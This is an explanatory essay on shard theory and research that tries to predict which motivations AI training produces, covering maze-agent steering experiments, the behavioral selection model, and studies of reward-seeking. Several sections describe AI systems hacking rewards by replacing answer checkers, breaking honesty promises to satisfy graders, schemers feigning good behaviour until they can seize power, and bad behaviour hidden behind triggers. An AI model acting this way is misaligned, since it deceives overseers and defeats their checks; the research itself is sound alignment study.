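Turner himself expected that the mouse would tend to go to the top-right region and then look for cheese, because training had most strongly reinforced cheese-seeking there. When a critic complained that shard theory was too informal to be proved wrong, he replied that his reasoning for this prediction was informal but people could still grade the prediction.

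### Which mazes lead to the cheese

Mini and colleagues ran the network in 10,000 mazes with the cheese in random places. They kept only mazes where the mouse has to choose between the path to the cheese and the path to the corner, and left out those with cheese in the top-right 5×5 squares. The point where the two paths split is called the decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239 mazes. In the team's first analysis, published in March 2023, the figure was 69.1%.

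The team then looked for properties of a maze that predict what the mouse will do. Always guessing "cheese" is right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model that uses three distances is right 82.4% of the time, which removes a little over a third of the errors. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable because the network chooses its actions partly at random.

The March analysis had included a fourth distance, from the decision square to the top-right region, but its effect ran in the opposite direction from what the team expected. In their reanalysis, Grietzer and Turner concluded that this effect was a statistical artefact. Many of the distances rise and fall together, so a model's estimate for one can be misleading because it compensates for another. The two therefore kept only distances whose effect stayed in the same direction whichever others they added or removed.

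Forecaster D had given a probability for every distance in the appendix, so these forecasts can be compared with the reanalysis. Each row gives the probability that a shorter distance makes the mouse more likely to take the cheese.

| Distance | Forecast | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | 90% | Strong evidence |
| Decision square to cheese, in steps | 73% | Strong evidence |
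| Decision square to cheese, straight line | 70% | Weak evidence |
| Cheese to top-right square, in steps | 92% | No stable effect |
| Cheese to top-right region, in steps | 82% | No stable effect |
| Cheese to top-right region, straight line | 80% | No stable effect |
| Decision square to top-right square or region (four versions) | 32–40% | Worse than always guessing "cheese" |

Forecaster D correctly expected the cheese's position to matter more than the fork's, but could not tell which measure of distance to the cheese would matter. Forecaster A expected straight-line distance to the cheese to matter and distance through the maze not to, nearly the reverse of what the team found.

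### The prediction about straight lines

The weak result in the third row matters most for shard theory. Before the project began, Turner had proposed a single behavioural experiment to test whether straight-line distance to the cheese affects the mouse even when the number of steps stays the same.

Suppose the mouse must walk 20 steps to reach the cheese in each of two mazes, but in one the cheese lies just behind a wall, two squares from the mouse. A mouse that values cheese, and values it less the longer it has to wait, should treat the two mazes alike. If the mouse instead has a cheese shard that becomes active in scenes resembling its past rewards, the cheese behind the wall should attract it more, because in training the mouse usually got its reward soon after it was close to the cheese.

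The March analysis reported the effect Turner had predicted, as did Mini and colleagues. But when they removed straight-line distance from their model, its accuracy dropped only from 82.4% to 81.7%. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, Peli and Alex found no drop. They had also edited mazes by hand to change one distance at a time. Adding steps to the path reliably made the mouse less likely to turn towards the cheese, but their few attempts to change only the straight-line distance gave mixed results. Turner later said he would not have made this effect a headline result.

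The strongest effect, that the mouse prefers cheese near the top-right corner, also fits shard theory, since cheese there resembles the cheese in training. But Peli and Alex suggested another possible explanation. In it, the mouse gets some value at every step from being near the corner and a fixed amount from reaching the cheese. It also discounts later value and doesn't know that the cheese ends the episode. It would then prefer cheese near the corner because it could fetch that cheese without spending much time away from the corner. This mouse would have one utility function with two terms. Peli and Alex doubted that such a model would predict the mouse's choices well, but they hadn't tried it and said it deserved a fair test.

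They also pointed out that choices at a single fork cannot show whether the mouse's priorities change as it moves. Testing that requires comparing what it does at many places in the same maze.

### Moving the cheese inside the network

Mini and colleagues then looked for the mouse's goals inside the network. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of numbers called activations. In eleven of these channels, the high values move when the cheese moves.

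To find out whether the network uses this information, the team replaced the eleven channels' values with those from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the mouse's most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, it changed in only 11%. The channels therefore pass on mainly the cheese's position, along with something else the team did not identify.

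A wider comparison over every free square in 30 mazes gave a less striking result. The action probabilities changed by 1.26% on average when the cheese in the other maze was in a random place, and by 0.88% when it was in the same place. For eleven channels picked at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. Mini and colleagues thought the result was weaker than it should be if the channels carried only the cheese's position.

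They could also redirect the mouse by setting one activation in one of these channels to 5.5. The mouse then often walked to the matching place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked best for places near the route from the start to the top-right corner. On 13×13 mazes, the probability of taking the right step towards the chosen square averaged 0.647 with this edit and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. If every step had those probabilities, the mouse would complete a ten-step path without a mistake about 1.3% and 2.6% of the time, respectively. Moving the real cheese redirected the mouse more reliably, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

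On the questionnaire, the five forecasters gave probabilities from 1% to 40% that the team could easily send the mouse to a range of places in at least 75% of mazes by editing no more than 0.01% of activations. Editing one activation out of 32,768 is well within that limit, but Mini and colleagues don't report how many mazes met the standard, so nobody can grade these forecasts exactly.

Another edit came closer to a clear result. The team recorded the network's activations in a maze with and without cheese, and called the difference the cheese vector. They then subtracted this vector from the activations at every step as the mouse moved through that maze. Across 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03, and the mouse usually went towards the corner instead. Forecasters B, D and E had given probabilities of 70%, 66% and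 50% that the team could cut cheese-finding by 90% without much harming the mouse's ability to reach the corner.

The cheese vector may affect what the mouse sees more than what it wants. Adding it did not make the mouse seek cheese more, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same place. In many mazes, subtracting the vector had the same effect as removing the cheese from the image. A network with one goal and a map would behave the same way if someone erased or moved the cheese on the map. Forecaster B had foreseen this difficulty, giving only about a 12% chance that the team could edit the mouse's aims separately from its skills in a way that went beyond changing where it perceives the cheese.

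An edit involving the corner is better evidence for more than one goal. The team copied a maze, gave the copy a path that reached higher in the top right, and used the difference in activations between the two mazes as a top-right vector. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to go to the corner. When the team added it and subtracted the cheese vector at the same time, the mouse ignored the cheese and went further into the corner than before. This combined effect is easier to explain if the network contains at least two influences. However, subtracting the top-right vector did not make the mouse less likely to go to the corner, and the team could not explain why.

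Mini and colleagues concluded that the network pursues several context-dependent goals, which was the second description in the questionnaire. Judged by that conclusion, Forecaster C did best, and E, who gave 80% to a single objective, did badly. But the mouse sometimes goes neither to the cheese nor to the corner. In one maze that the team often used, it settles well below the corner, and the team at first dismissed such cases as exceptions. B and D, who expected something stranger, could reasonably claim to be partly right.

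### Seeing cheese and acting on it

A later study of the same network tested whether the influence of cheese depends on context. The study removed the inner walls from a 15×15 maze and recorded which way the mouse would move from every square. With no cheese, the mouse headed for the top-right corner only when it was near another edge or corner, and in the middle it had no clear preference. Adding cheese strongly changed the mouse's direction on nearby squares but hardly affected it on distant ones.

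The author wrongly expected the later layers of the network to lose information about the cheese when the mouse was far away. Simple statistical models detected from the activations whether there was cheese in the maze, with perfect accuracy at most layers and about 90% at the layer that determines the action. But in the later layers, adding cheese changed the activations a lot when the mouse was next to it and very little when the mouse was about four diagonal squares away.

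The network can therefore detect cheese without acting on it, which fits the definition of a shard as an influence that is active in certain contexts. The lack of a clear preference in the middle of the maze also makes it less likely that the mouse just values distant cheese slightly. If it did, it should still walk towards the cheese when nothing else attracts it.

However, an empty maze is very different from anything in the network's training, so the network's behaviour there may reveal little about how it handles ordinary mazes. A patch of yellow is also easy to detect in a picture that contains almost nothing else. The results are correlations, because the author never changed the network's representation of distance to see whether its behaviour changed too. They also come from one network and one size of maze.

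### The DreamerV3 disagreement

A commenter on the reanalysis thought the network was too weak to support conclusions about smarter agents. A better-trained network might learn an explicit method for finding paths, and the commenter expected that "it is trying to get the cheese" would then describe it more simply and accurately than a list of shards. They predicted the same for agents in general by the time they reached human-level ability, if not sooner.

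Turner answered that the network was strong enough for its task, because it reached the cheese in nearly every training episode, and so did a version with a quarter as many channels. He thought this type of network was badly suited to representing an explicit search. He also objected to the contrast, since an agent made of shards can choose actions by their expected consequences without one fixed objective for all situations. He offered to bet that shards would remain the better description, and thought they already were for humans and GPT-4.

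The commenter proposed a test with DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning algorithm that also learns a model of its environment. It would train on the same mazes, with cheese only in the top-right region, and then face mazes with cheese anywhere. The two sides gave these expectations:

| Share of test mazes in which DreamerV3 gets the cheese | Commenter | Turner |
|---|---|---|
| Over 69% | Expected | Would not be surprised |
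| Over 90% | Even odds | Somewhat surprised |
| Over 99% | 20% | Very surprised |

Turner offered to study the algorithm and name odds if he and the commenter disagreed enough to bet. The commenter suggested paying someone a small bounty to run the experiment. The discussion ended without a bet or a result.

One run would have been weak evidence. If "somewhat surprised" means a probability of 20%, a score above 90% would be 2.5 times as likely on the commenter's view as on Turner's. Someone who started with 50% on each view would then put about 71% on the commenter's. Turner also said that the outcome would make little difference to shard theory as an account of language models, the systems he cared about most.

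### From the training set-up to the strength of each influence

These experiments support shard theory's account of what training can produce. Turner had asked Soares why an agent wouldn't come to value the target as well as its proxies, and this mouse seems to have learned both. The target and the proxy both affect its behaviour, and which has more influence depends on the maze.

The diamond story needs more than this, because its trainers have to know before training that the target will be the stronger influence. Turner's team ran an existing network in thousands of mazes and fitted their statistical model to its choices. The model predicts what this network will do in a new maze, but not what a new network will do after different training. The questionnaire also covered only one training set-up, and it had no question for forecasters about how often the mouse would choose the cheese over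 the corner.

The training set-up affected how the other networks trained by Langosco and colleagues responded to cheese. Those trained with cheese in a 1×1 or 2×2 region ignored cheese outside the top-right 5×5 squares. Mini and colleagues fitted their three-distance model to each of the 13 networks with larger regions, using about 550 mazes for each. Two of the distances had effects in the same direction in all 13 networks. The third, straight-line distance to the cheese, had no effect in three networks and a slight effect in the wrong direction in a fourth. The strength of the effects followed no obvious trend as the region grew, though Mini and colleagues warn that the exact figures are unreliable.

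Langosco and colleagues found that the mouse gets better at finding cheese elsewhere as the region grows, but that it keeps using the corner as a proxy until the region is quite large. In CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs right to reach a coin, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels was enough to greatly reduce the agent's tendency to run past it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them wherever they were. These figures measure variety in different ways and suggest no common rule for how much variety a new environment would need.

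A commenter on the reanalysis predicted the results of other training set-ups. With a 15×15 region, the commenter expected the mouse to find the cheese more than 95% of the time. Turner replied with the curve from Langosco and colleagues and praised the prediction, though he had found a few videos in which that mouse missed the cheese. The commenter also expected small changes to the training to produce a mouse that goes only for cheese. Turner doubted that many small changes would do this, but thought scattering the possible cheese positions over the whole maze might nearly do it.

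The commenter then asked where shard theory predicts a mouse would go when it failed to find the cheese, if it had been trained with cheese in either the top-right or the bottom-right corner. Turner's first guess was that it would go far to the right and end up either high or low. He didn't know whether it would learn a general tendency to go right, a separate shard for each corner, or something else.

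## Models that try to predict which motivations training produces

Shard theory has no procedure for turning a description of training into a forecast, so Turner could only guess where a mouse trained with two corners would go. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) propose such a procedure in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. In their model, an AI tends to end up with motivations that made it act in ways that caused training to keep those motivations.

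### Influence and selection

The model deals in cognitive patterns, which are computations inside an AI that influence its actions, sometimes only in certain contexts. This is nearly the definition of a shard, and their example is Turner's robot that grabs trash when it sees some. A pattern's influence is the difference it makes to what the AI does. One could measure it by removing the pattern and calculating how far the AI's action probabilities move, using a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose a robot approaches a diamond with probability 0.9, but only 0.5 once someone removes its diamond pattern. The pattern's influence in that situation is

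0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51.

In front of a wall, where removing the pattern changes nothing, its influence is 0.

Training selects a pattern when it increases the pattern's influence. A motivation, or "X-seeker", is a pattern that favours actions it predicts will lead to X. X can be long-term power, or something as small as a closing bracket after every opening one. Mallen and Shlegeris use motivations to predict behaviour, without assuming that the network contains a part that looks like one.

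To work out which motivations training selects, they draw a graph of causes and effects. For an AI that learns to write code, a simplified version is:

actions → tests passed, and a grade from a reward model → reward → influence in deployment → long-term results

A reward model is a second network that grades answers. Deployment is the period when people use the AI for real work. When an action is rewarded, training strengthens the patterns that favoured it, which gives those patterns more influence.

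A forecaster then places each candidate motivation on the graph. An AI that wants its code to pass tests is pursuing a cause of reward, so training will select that motivation. An AI that wants many paperclips in the distant future is pursuing an effect of its influence. If it understands its situation, it will also earn high rewards in order to keep that influence. Other cases depend on what the AI is able to do. An AI that wants a high number in the file that records its rewards will gain influence if it raises the number by passing tests, but not if it edits the file.

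### A hundred coding tasks

Suppose an AI trains on 100 coding tasks, and the tests for five of them are wrong, so correct code fails them. It gets a reward of 1 for each task where its code passes.

| What the AI wants | 95 tasks with good tests | 5 tasks with wrong tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| To write correct code | 95 | 0 | 95 |
| To pass the tests | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| To earn reward | 95 | 5 | 100 |
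| Power later on, for some long-term end | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| To write correct code, but to match the test when the two conflict | 95 | 5 | 100 |

The developers wanted the first motivation, but it is the only one that loses reward. Turner's trainers would have the same problem if they mistook some fakes for diamonds.

Training can still produce the intended motivation even if it earns five points less reward. Mallen and Shlegeris compare selection to Bayesian reasoning, where a hypothesis that fits the data slightly worse can still be the most probable if it was probable enough to begin with. If each round of training multiplied a motivation's weight by the reward it earns, "pass the tests" would gain on "write correct code" by a factor of 100/95 per round. If correct code started with 100 times the weight, it would still be about eight times ahead after 50 rounds but would have fallen behind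 after 90. Mallen and Shlegeris don't commit to this or any similar growth rule, and they don't expect training to optimise behaviour completely. Many current models probably never discover some of the cheats that would have earned them more reward.

### Three kinds of motivation that fit equally well

Mallen and Shlegeris describe three groups of motivations that can earn the maximum in such a set-up.

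Fitness-seekers want reward, or something close to it on the graph, such as influence in deployment. Developers could tell these two motivations apart by credibly offering the AI a high reward for doing something harmful. An AI that wants reward would accept, even knowing that the developers would then retrain it, while one that wants influence would refuse to avoid revealing its motivation.

Schemers want something that results from having influence, such as the distant paperclips, and they earn reward in order to get it. Once deployed, they will probably try to gain lasting power.

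The remaining group consists of mixtures of narrow drives, which Mallen and Shlegeris call kludges. Each drive only has to produce rewarded behavior in the situations where it is active, and together the drives cover all of training. How such an AI behaves in a new situation depends on exactly which drives it has.

A shard-theory agent begins as a kludge. Turner's agent later becomes something like a schemer, since it waits until it can take over. The proxy that no contrast scene could remove, "what trainers reward", is a fitness-seeking motivation.

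One argument against kludges is that they do badly in new training environments. If an AI has no narrow drive that suits a new task but knows what would earn reward there, training will strengthen whatever makes it act on that knowledge. Over many new tasks, this favours a general motivation over a collection of narrow ones. But developers may use only a few kinds of reward, in which case one drive for each kind would be enough.

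### What the priors have to decide

If all three groups earn 100, selection does not change their relative weights, so an AI that starts with weights of 0.7 on a kludge, 0.2 on fitness-seeking and 0.1 on scheming ends with the same weights. The forecast then depends on what Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors, their catch-all for every consideration except selection by behaviour.

| Consideration | What it favours | Why |
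|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Behaviour close to that of the pre-trained model | Training may never explore the alternatives |
| Simplicity | Fitness-seeking and scheming | One general motivation may need fewer parameters than many special ones |
| Counting | Scheming | A great many long-term goals would lead to it |
| Speed | Kludges, then fitness-seeking | A narrow drive needs less reasoning, and a schemer must also work out why reward helps |
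| Disuse | Fitness-seeking | A schemer that only ever pursues reward in training may lose its other goals |
| Salience | The intended motivation | Developers describe it to the AI, or it is a natural abstraction |

These considerations support different predictions, and nobody has measured how much each one matters. One reader objected that counting possible goals proves nothing without an account of which goals a neural network is likely to learn. Another thought speed was just another selection pressure, since slowness matters only if it reduces reward. Mallen agreed that this holds for an explicit penalty on long answers, but said a network's depth also limits how many steps of reasoning it can do in one pass, whatever the reward.

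The model narrows the gap that critics found in the diamond story. Before training begins, trainers can list the rewards that each candidate motivation would miss, to check whether their own mistakes put the target value at a disadvantage. This makes Wentworth's worry about fakes more precise. But for motivations that would miss no rewards, the model leads to the same conclusion the critics reached, that training data cannot distinguish features that always occur together in it. A forecast still requires numbers for the priors, and those numbers would have to reflect most of the choices that Steiner called free parameters.

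Turner's story and this model also make opposite assumptions about how much the order of training matters. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that their model is of little use if each update depends heavily on what the AI has already learned. In their example, an AI that gets caught cheating early never tries that cheat again, although a subtler version would have received more reward. Turner needs history to matter in this way, because he relies on an early diamond shard to hold off later rivals. The behavioral selection model therefore predicts badly under the conditions that would help his story. The evidence is mixed. In the mazes of Brown and Young, the order of training goals explained little of what agents preferred. But *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates a rich-get-richer effect, in which the solution an AI learns depends on the strategies it happens to try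 first.

One reader recommended the essay but said it leaves out reflection, which they expected to be among the main influences on the motivations of powerful AIs. In 2026 Mallen agreed that this was a crucial omission and wrote that reflection and deliberation might even be the dominant cause of those motivations. Mallen still considers the model quite predictive in the short to medium term. In the diamond story, the model could at best predict which shards the agent brings to the values handshake.

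### How varied training could favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, an essay from March 2026, turns part of the behavioral selection model into equations. It divides an AI's attempts at a task by whether the AI reasons about how to get reward. The AI gets better at each kind of attempt with practice, and what it learns in one environment partly carries over to others. Reasoning about reward becomes more common as long as it leads to more success than not reasoning about it.

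A simplified version with invented numbers shows why variety in training environments matters. Suppose the AI reasons about reward in 1% of its attempts, and each training step adds the current advantage of doing so to the log odds that it does. The advantage starts at 0.1 and shrinks by 5% per step as the AI gets better at the task without such reasoning. The advantages add up to 0.1/0.05 = 2, which multiplies the odds by about 7 and raises the share to 7%. Now suppose the AI trains in four environments, and its habit of reasoning about reward carries over fully between them but its skill at each task doesn't. Each environment then adds 2, for a total of 8, which multiplies the odds by about 3,000 and raises the share to 97%.

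The essay's fuller model gives a similar result if reasoning about reward helps on average and carries over at least as well as ordinary skills do. An AI that starts out less inclined to reason about reward can still end up doing so most of the time if its training is varied enough.

Turner's curriculum of chess, mazes and other hard tasks is varied too, but every task ends with a diamond, so wanting diamonds should carry over from one task to the next about as well as wanting reward does. Developers who train an AI on programming, conversation and research have no similar object to put at the end of every task.

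The author warns against taking the details seriously. For example, the model assumes that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help an AI that reasons about reward, which is probably false. A commenter wanted the model to include how hard each skill is to learn. The essay proposes testing the equations on language models in which researchers have measured, or even set, how much reasoning about reward helps and how well it carries over.

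### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

An AI that wants what its developers want and one that wants a good grade behave alike whenever the grader rewards the right thing. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated these motives by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other set, these preferences are reversed. Any resulting difference in the copies' behavior shows how far the model follows the grader.

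The researchers didn't simply state the grader's preference in the prompt, because models can recognise that as a test. In one example, a model said it should choose what users wanted because graders would reward that.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run with no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish only by breaking that promise.

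| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding evaluations, the model also increasingly chose the coding style that the grader preferred. Its choices changed much less over the run when the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and developers. Deliberately training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to reward hack had a similar effect, raising its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

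These results count against Turner's prediction that reward-seeking will not arise spontaneously, at least as Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking. Under Turner's narrower definition, a reward optimizer must prefer the reward to finishing the task, and a model that breaks a promise in order to finish has not shown that preference. The method also can't distinguish fitness-seekers, which want good grades for their own sake, from schemers, which want them as a means to something else.

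It does offer a way to test whether an agent is pursuing reward itself, a proxy that Turner's contrast scenes could not separate from the diamond. Trainers can't reward an agent for doing something they don't reward, but they can change what it believes they reward and see whether it still goes to the diamond.

### The same reward under different instructions

In the example of the 100 coding tasks, an AI that follows an instruction to write correct code earns 95. Suppose the developers instead instruct it to pass the tests even where the tests are wrong. An AI that wants to follow instructions now earns 100, so training no longer works against that motivation. Developers can remove the instruction after training and hope that the AI stops cheating. This technique is called inoculation prompting.

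In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested it by training the language model Qwen 2 7B to copy bad solutions to programming problems. Each solution returned a fixed answer that passed the one visible test but failed on other inputs. In some runs, the researchers added an instruction to every problem that asked for this kind of code. On new problems without the instruction, these models cheated less and gave more correct solutions than a model trained on the same code without it. With two of the four instructions, the model did better than it had before training. Instructions about unrelated matters helped much less, so the benefit did not come merely from changing the prompt between training and testing.

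They also found a rule for choosing an instruction in advance. The more strongly an instruction brings out the unwanted behaviour before training, the better it tends to protect against learning that behaviour. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases they tested. The rule failed for the Qwen model because none of the instructions made it cheat before training.

Small changes in wording can matter a lot. The researchers tried to stop Google's Gemma 2B from learning to agree with users who are wrong. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond", which few trainers would have expected to matter, made it much less effective.

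These models learned from examples, but *Steering RL Training* describes a test that used rewards to train Qwen3-4B on programming problems. The model could cheat by replacing the function that checked its answers. With no countermeasure, it went from almost never cheating to cheating on 79% of the test problems. The researchers then kept the same reward but added instructions that encouraged the model to exploit the flaw, and removed them for the final test. Some of the models trained this way cheated rarely, while others had learned to cheat almost completely. The instruction that best prevented cheating also harmed the model's programming the most. According to the same essay, Anthropic had more success with a larger model, where inoculation during reinforcement learning kept reward hacking from spreading into other kinds of misbehaviour.

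A training story therefore has to specify what the trainers tell the AI as well as what they reward. The experiment in which GPT-4o-mini learned to hack from honest programs also suggests this, since the extra hacking appeared when researchers removed an encouragement to hack. But all of these tests measured behaviour, and a model that no longer cheats under ordinary prompts may still have a motive to cheat. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide bad behaviour so that it appears only with particular triggers, and that models trained with an inoculation prompt can still misbehave under some system prompts.

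### How well anyone can forecast side effects

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, tested forecasts of how training changes traits it does not target. They tried to strengthen 24 traits, such as cooperation, power-seeking and risk-taking, one at a time in three language models, and measured how much the other traits changed. One of their methods was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, here 50 for each trait. The table gives the correlation between each kind of forecast and this training's side effects, where 1 means the forecast ranked the effects perfectly and 0 means it was useless.

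| Basis of the forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Side effects of the same training in the other two models | 0.71 |
| Side effects of telling the same model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| Average side effects of training the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Best forecast by Claude Opus 5.5 from a description of the experiment | 0.35 |
| How the traits go together in people | 0.32 |
| The model's prediction about itself | 0.24 |

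The best forecasts came from running the experiment on something else, but they accounted for only about half of the variation in the ranking (0.71² ≈ 0.5). Claude's best forecast accounted for about an eighth.

Claude made its forecasts under several hypotheses, including that training settles on the simplest feature that fits the data. None of them clearly improved on the forecasts Claude made using its own judgement. A general principle like simplicity bias may be true but still hard to use for predicting particular traits.

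Some side effects would have surprised most trainers. Training for cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests, and training a model to claim sentience strengthened its self-preservation. When Hunter and colleagues strengthened traits by reward instead of by fine-tuning on examples, the side effects of the two methods correlated at only 0.42, so a forecast for one method may not hold for another.

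They ran each combination only once, and their example answers rarely showed one trait without hints of others. Some of what they measured may therefore come from the examples rather than from how the models learn. Still, the findings support Turner's plan to study value formation in smaller systems first, if those systems receive nearly the same training as the large one. The results give less support to forecasts based only on a theory and a description of the training.

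### Laws that link training to values

In *Shard theory alignment has important, often-overlooked free parameters*, Steiner had called for research of this kind in moderately complex environments, such as Atari games and simulated robots. Researchers would build curricula that lead agents to generalise in different ways, and try to predict the results. Steiner thought this would be worthwhile even if shard theory failed. Turner replied that he had proposed much the same thing the previous July.

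The maze experiments of Brown and Young are close to what both of them wanted. *Developmental Cognitive Interpretability*, a research agenda from May 2026 that builds on those experiments, sets out four assumptions that would have to hold for the approach to work on larger systems:

1. An AI's behaviour in new situations has some structure.
2. A few understandable quantities, such as how much it values certain things, capture that structure.
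3. Information about the training is enough to predict those quantities.
4. A rule learned from similar AIs also works for new kinds of training and new situations.

In the mazes, these quantities were 24 scores for each agent, one for each combination of colour and shape. An agent prefers object a to object b with probability 1/(1 + e^−(v_a − v_b)), where v_a and v_b are the objects' scores. For example, it prefers an object that scores 2 to one that scores 1 about 73% of the time. The model predicted the scores of agents whose training history it had not seen.

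For language models, the agenda cites evidence for the first two assumptions but says that nobody has directly demonstrated the other two. Hunter and colleagues' results give some support to the idea of learning from similar AIs. They are less encouraging about predicting from training information alone, although a forecaster with a fitted model might do much better than Claude did with a written description. The agenda also proposes turning shard theory and the behavioral selection model into mathematical models that make numerical predictions, but leaves this for later.

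Trainers could reduce the need for such laws by checking the AI during training, as Turner suggested for the diamond concept and the first diamond shard. Mallen and Shlegeris think looking inside the network has one advantage: an AI has little deliberate control over how its computations appear at a low level, so it can't easily fake them. They add that the tools may be unreliable enough that accidental changes in the network could produce false readings. Early readings also have to help predict what comes later. The earlier version of o3 showed a difference of 16 points, and its developers could not have predicted the later difference of 78 points from that figure alone.

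### A fair test of the diamond story

In *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo (2025) imagined an AI that can do the work of research engineers and estimated the probability that each of several kinds of goal would feature prominently in its behaviour. Kokotajlo gave reward 50%, while two colleagues gave it 5% and 20%. For proxies, the three gave 50%, 80% and 50% respectively. The figures can add up to more than 100% because an AI may have several goals. Scoring these forecasts would require first deciding what counts as featuring prominently, a weakness similar to the maze questionnaire's.

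A test of the diamond story could avoid this as follows:

1. The forecaster receives a full description of a training set-up and lists the features that the agent might come to follow, including "other".
2. Before training, the forecaster gives each feature a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1.
3. Someone else fixes a set of choices in which the features conflict, such as a rough diamond beside a convincing fake, and a rule for naming the winner. For example, a feature wins if the agent follows it in at least 80% of the choices where it conflicts with the others, and "other" wins if none does.
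4. The trainers train the agent, give it the choices without any reward, and name the winner.
5. The forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability that they gave to the winner. Scores closer to zero are better.

Suppose a shard theorist assigns a probability of 0.7 to the AI valuing diamonds, 0.2 to it valuing things that look like diamonds, and 0.1 to it valuing anything else. A sceptic who thinks nobody can tell assigns a third to each.

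| Winner | Shard theorist's score | Sceptic's score |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond | −0.36 | −1.10 |
| Lookalike | −1.61 | −1.10 |
| Other | −2.30 | −1.10 |

If the lookalike turns out to be correct, a shard theorist who confidently predicted otherwise does worse than someone who claimed to know nothing.

Testing one agent would provide little evidence, because even a forecaster whose probabilities are exactly right will lose to the sceptic 30% of the time. Over many agents, the shard theorist can expect an average score of −0.80 if the probabilities are right. If "other" wins 10% of the time, as forecast, the shard theorist's average score beats the sceptic's only when diamonds win more than about 46% of the time.

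The agents should also come from many different set-ups that vary the lighting, the order of tasks and the number of fakes. If a forecaster sees the results of one set-up and then correctly predicts more runs of it, that shows only that the runs resemble each other. Doing better than equal odds is also an easy test. Since the best forecasts in the study by Hunter and colleagues came from other models with the same training, a theory of value formation should have to beat a forecaster who assumes that the next agent will turn out like the most similar one so far.

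A good average score is not enough for a predictive guarantee. If trainers pick 300 set-ups at random from a stated range and every agent follows real diamonds, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the set-ups in that range would fail, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. This covers only how agents behave in the chosen tests, at the stage when they are tested. An agent that can recognise the tests could pass them for other reasons, and an agent's values could change later if it reflects on them.
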